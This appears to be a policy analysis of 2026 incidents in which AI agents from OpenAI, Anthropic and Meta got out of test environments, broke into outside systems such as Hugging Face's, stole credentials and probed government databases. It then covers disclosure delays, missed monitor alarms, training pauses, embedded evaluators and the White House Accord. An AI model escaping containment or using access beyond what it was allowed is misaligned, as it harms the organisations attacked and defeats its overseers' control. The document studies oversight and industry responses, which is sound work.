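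Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day but did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. An internal OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN panel's finding that the agents built a new message board within days of OpenAI wiping the one they were using.

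| Incident | When it happened | When the developer understood it | Disclosure to victims and the public | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Key events from 7 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face went public on 16 July; OpenAI contacted it about stolen credentials on 20 July | The victim |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | July | Public on 30 July | Anthropic |
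| Claude Mythos 5 acts without authorisation in a British government test | — | — | Public on 4 August | The outside assessor |
| Meta's models enter real systems | During testing before release | — | Public by 26 August | Meta |
| OpenAI's agents probe government databases, including Australia's national health system | Over several months | — | Public by the end of September | — |

Axios mentions Meta's admission briefly, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* only lists the Australian case among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. Neither article gives enough dates to work out how long the company took to disclose the case.

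The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, like much of the under-reporting in hospitals, occurred mostly because people did not notice or understand the incidents. Anthropic did not detect its first break-in for about three months, but it published its findings no more than ten days after OpenAI had recognised its own role in the Hugging Face attack. A duty to search test records might have helped, but a shorter legal deadline would not have helped in either case, because it would have started only when the company understood what had happened.

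The law had little to do with these disclosures. The Hugging Face attack fell below California's reporting threshold, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Europe's rules may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the attack. But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent once the victim had gone public. California's attorney general now alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI. If he is right, the well-known cases would be a small part of a complete register.

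### What Anthropic did with OpenAI's disclosure

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic credits a disclosure by its rival OpenAI with prompting its own investigation in July. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of past evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems from an outside partner's test environment, where an internet connection had been left open by mistake.

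OpenAI's news gave Anthropic a reason to check all 141,000 transcripts, in which it found four incidents. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its evaluations after running them. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, a random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the four. Anthropic had also tested its models for misaligned behaviour before release, but it later conceded that those tests gave no warning of a problem this severe.

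Anthropic then paused testing of unreleased models' hacking abilities by its own staff and outside partners. It added a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to adopt similar precautions. Because OpenAI's models had found a way out of a sealed environment, Anthropic strengthened the environments as well as checking how staff had configured them. Its researchers also used the published details to build simulations of the attack.

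Anthropic would probably have discovered some of its problems without OpenAI's disclosure. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported its own incident with Claude on 4 August. But that case was separate from the break-ins, which might have stayed hidden for much longer. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure of a danger that both companies faced, and it had good reason to act whether or not OpenAI slowed down.

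### What the companies paused

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It did not make these measures conditional on what its rivals did.

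In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after another agent got past network restrictions. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

For several weeks, Anthropic stopped training its unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. Tests of hacking ability had also restarted. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes this pause as similar to OpenAI's but apparently smaller.

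The dates make it less likely that the two companies were responding to each other, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported Anthropic's pause alongside OpenAI's. Anthropic announced its pause 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. By then Anthropic's pause had lasted several weeks and was largely over, so it must have begun before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI might have told Anthropic about its own pause privately, but neither company has described such an exchange.

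Anthropic had also slowed some of its work before the incidents became known, and no rival's disclosure had prompted it to do so. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

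OpenAI's new safeguards include something close to a response plan. If a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. Rivals therefore have a specific trigger and action to look for, but OpenAI alone decides whether the trigger has occurred. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

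### Calls for a common pace

By the end of August, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but it did not call for a pause. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta.

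The signatories agreed only in part. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in.

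Amodei proposed three steps in his essay of 12 September: embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Hassabis supported the general direction but said that details remained to be settled. Amodei thought the more ambitious international agreements were unlikely, and believed that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far democracies could slow down.

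Some private coordination had already begun. By mid-September, Lehane said, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared this to airlines, which compete for passengers but cooperate on safety standards. Business Today reports that the companies were also discussing an industry standards body. Altman told staff that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

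Neither report describes a shared limit on training or a penalty for exceeding one. Lehane's comparison with airlines supports sharing lessons more than slowing down together, since airlines that exchange safety information do not usually agree to fly less. Kitson mentions a bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would give companies a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would make it legally safer to exchange warnings but would not cover an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

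### Embedded evaluators in practice

Outside assessors used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do embedded evaluations.

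The review of the attack itself had severe limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings of late May and 27 June fell outside that period. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the reviewers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'.

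Anthropic was the first of the two to act on its pledge. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic itself pays for the work but considers pooled or government funding better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

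Six METR staff now have offices and equipment at Anthropic and can see roughly what its own risk assessors see, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, for example, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what reviewers published, partly to protect trade secrets.

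OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ widely:

| Assessor and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors planned | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
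| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; contact with staff who lack prior approval goes through OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

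Safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

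Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He considers Goodfire's role close to ordinary contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, which is hard to reconcile with the continuing access that embedded evaluators are supposed to have.

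Rivals have already learned something about the pace of development from METR's work at Anthropic. In November, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. The public version also lacks some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

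By that estimate, the summer's pauses look small. If progress has doubled in speed, 52 weeks now bring as much progress as 104 weeks used to. Two weeks of complete inactivity would reduce that to 100 weeks' worth, and neither company was completely inactive. According to NPR, METR's findings prompted calls for new regulation. A rival that wanted to match Anthropic's pace would have learned from the same findings that it needed to speed up.

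### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. It describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' capabilities during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to verify that controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process.

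The accord contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The companies later accepted target dates for starting the audits and reviews, but these are no more enforceable than the rest. The accord also sets no limit on capability or computing power, so Gan's model predicts it will not slow the race. Critics point out that the leading developers already had safety teams, outside testers and some board oversight. In September, several of these developers had publicly asked for stricter measures than the ones they signed.

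The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI cites its commitments under the accord as a reason for the November assessments and does not mention Altman's earlier promise. A commitment signed alongside the president may be harder to ignore than one posted on social media. But the accord also let OpenAI judge itself by a vague requirement for an independent auditor, which is easier to meet than a promise of employee-like access.

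The day after the signing, the FTC disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The inquiry, which had begun weeks earlier, concerns how the companies contain their models and what they disclose about incidents. Unlike the accord's auditors, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. It reportedly plans to question METR as well, which could make staff more careful about what they tell an embedded evaluator.

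### What caused the restraint?

The companies' own alarming experiences explain most of the pauses. OpenAI's agents had entered its internal systems as well as Hugging Face's, so it would have needed to secure its research clusters even without competitors. OpenAI resumed work as new protections became available, and Anthropic restarted its tests and training once monitors were in place. If either company had been holding back on condition that its rivals did the same, its decision to resume should have depended on what those rivals were doing.

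Public and legal pressure probably mattered more for the adoption of embedded evaluators than for the first pauses. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The California lawsuit is a weaker explanation for the November agreements, because the state sued on 16 November, three days after the date of Transluce's announcement. But OpenAI had known about California's investigation since September and may have wanted evidence that it was keeping its promises before the state sued.

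Altman's pledge comes closest to being a response to a rival's restraint, because he made it after Anthropic had committed to the same step. But he promised access, which requires a company to give up some secrecy and staff time, and said nothing about training more slowly. The two companies then offered very different terms, and Anthropic did not withdraw METR's access when OpenAI offered less. Neither company's commitment therefore seems to have depended on whether the other kept its own.

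OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have done more in private than is publicly known. They were in contact while some of the restrictions were still in force, and the antitrust suit over their public statements gives them a reason not to disclose any understanding about the speed of development. But a secret understanding would not reassure a developer left out of the talks, and no outsider could tell whether the participants were keeping to it.

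### Coordination or self-protection?

Supporters of the companies' approach can point to practical cooperation. OpenAI published details that Anthropic used to find and fix its own weaknesses, researchers at rival companies signed the same letter, and two competitors let some of the same assessors evaluate them. Anthropic has said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. On this view, the companies are building what they need to slow down together safely, and it is too early to expect a joint limit.

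Sceptics think established companies are trying to shape the rules to their advantage. Ferguson, the head of the FTC, has called the safety campaign a way to build a moat against competitors. The accord suggests that its measures might eventually become law, which would raise the problem Sacks described, that only large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs. The companies' attempts to control what evaluators publish also fit this view.

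Self-interest of this kind is not a full explanation, because a voluntary accord imposes no costs on smaller rivals until Congress turns it into law, and Kitson considered legislation before the end of 2026 unlikely. Competitors also gained time while OpenAI's training was on hold. The two accounts differ most clearly over limits that would mainly affect the leading companies, such as a cap on the largest training runs. A company seeking protection from smaller rivals would be expected to favour audits and resist such a cap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for development limits that would apply to everyone, but by late November neither had announced a limit that it would observe if the other did.
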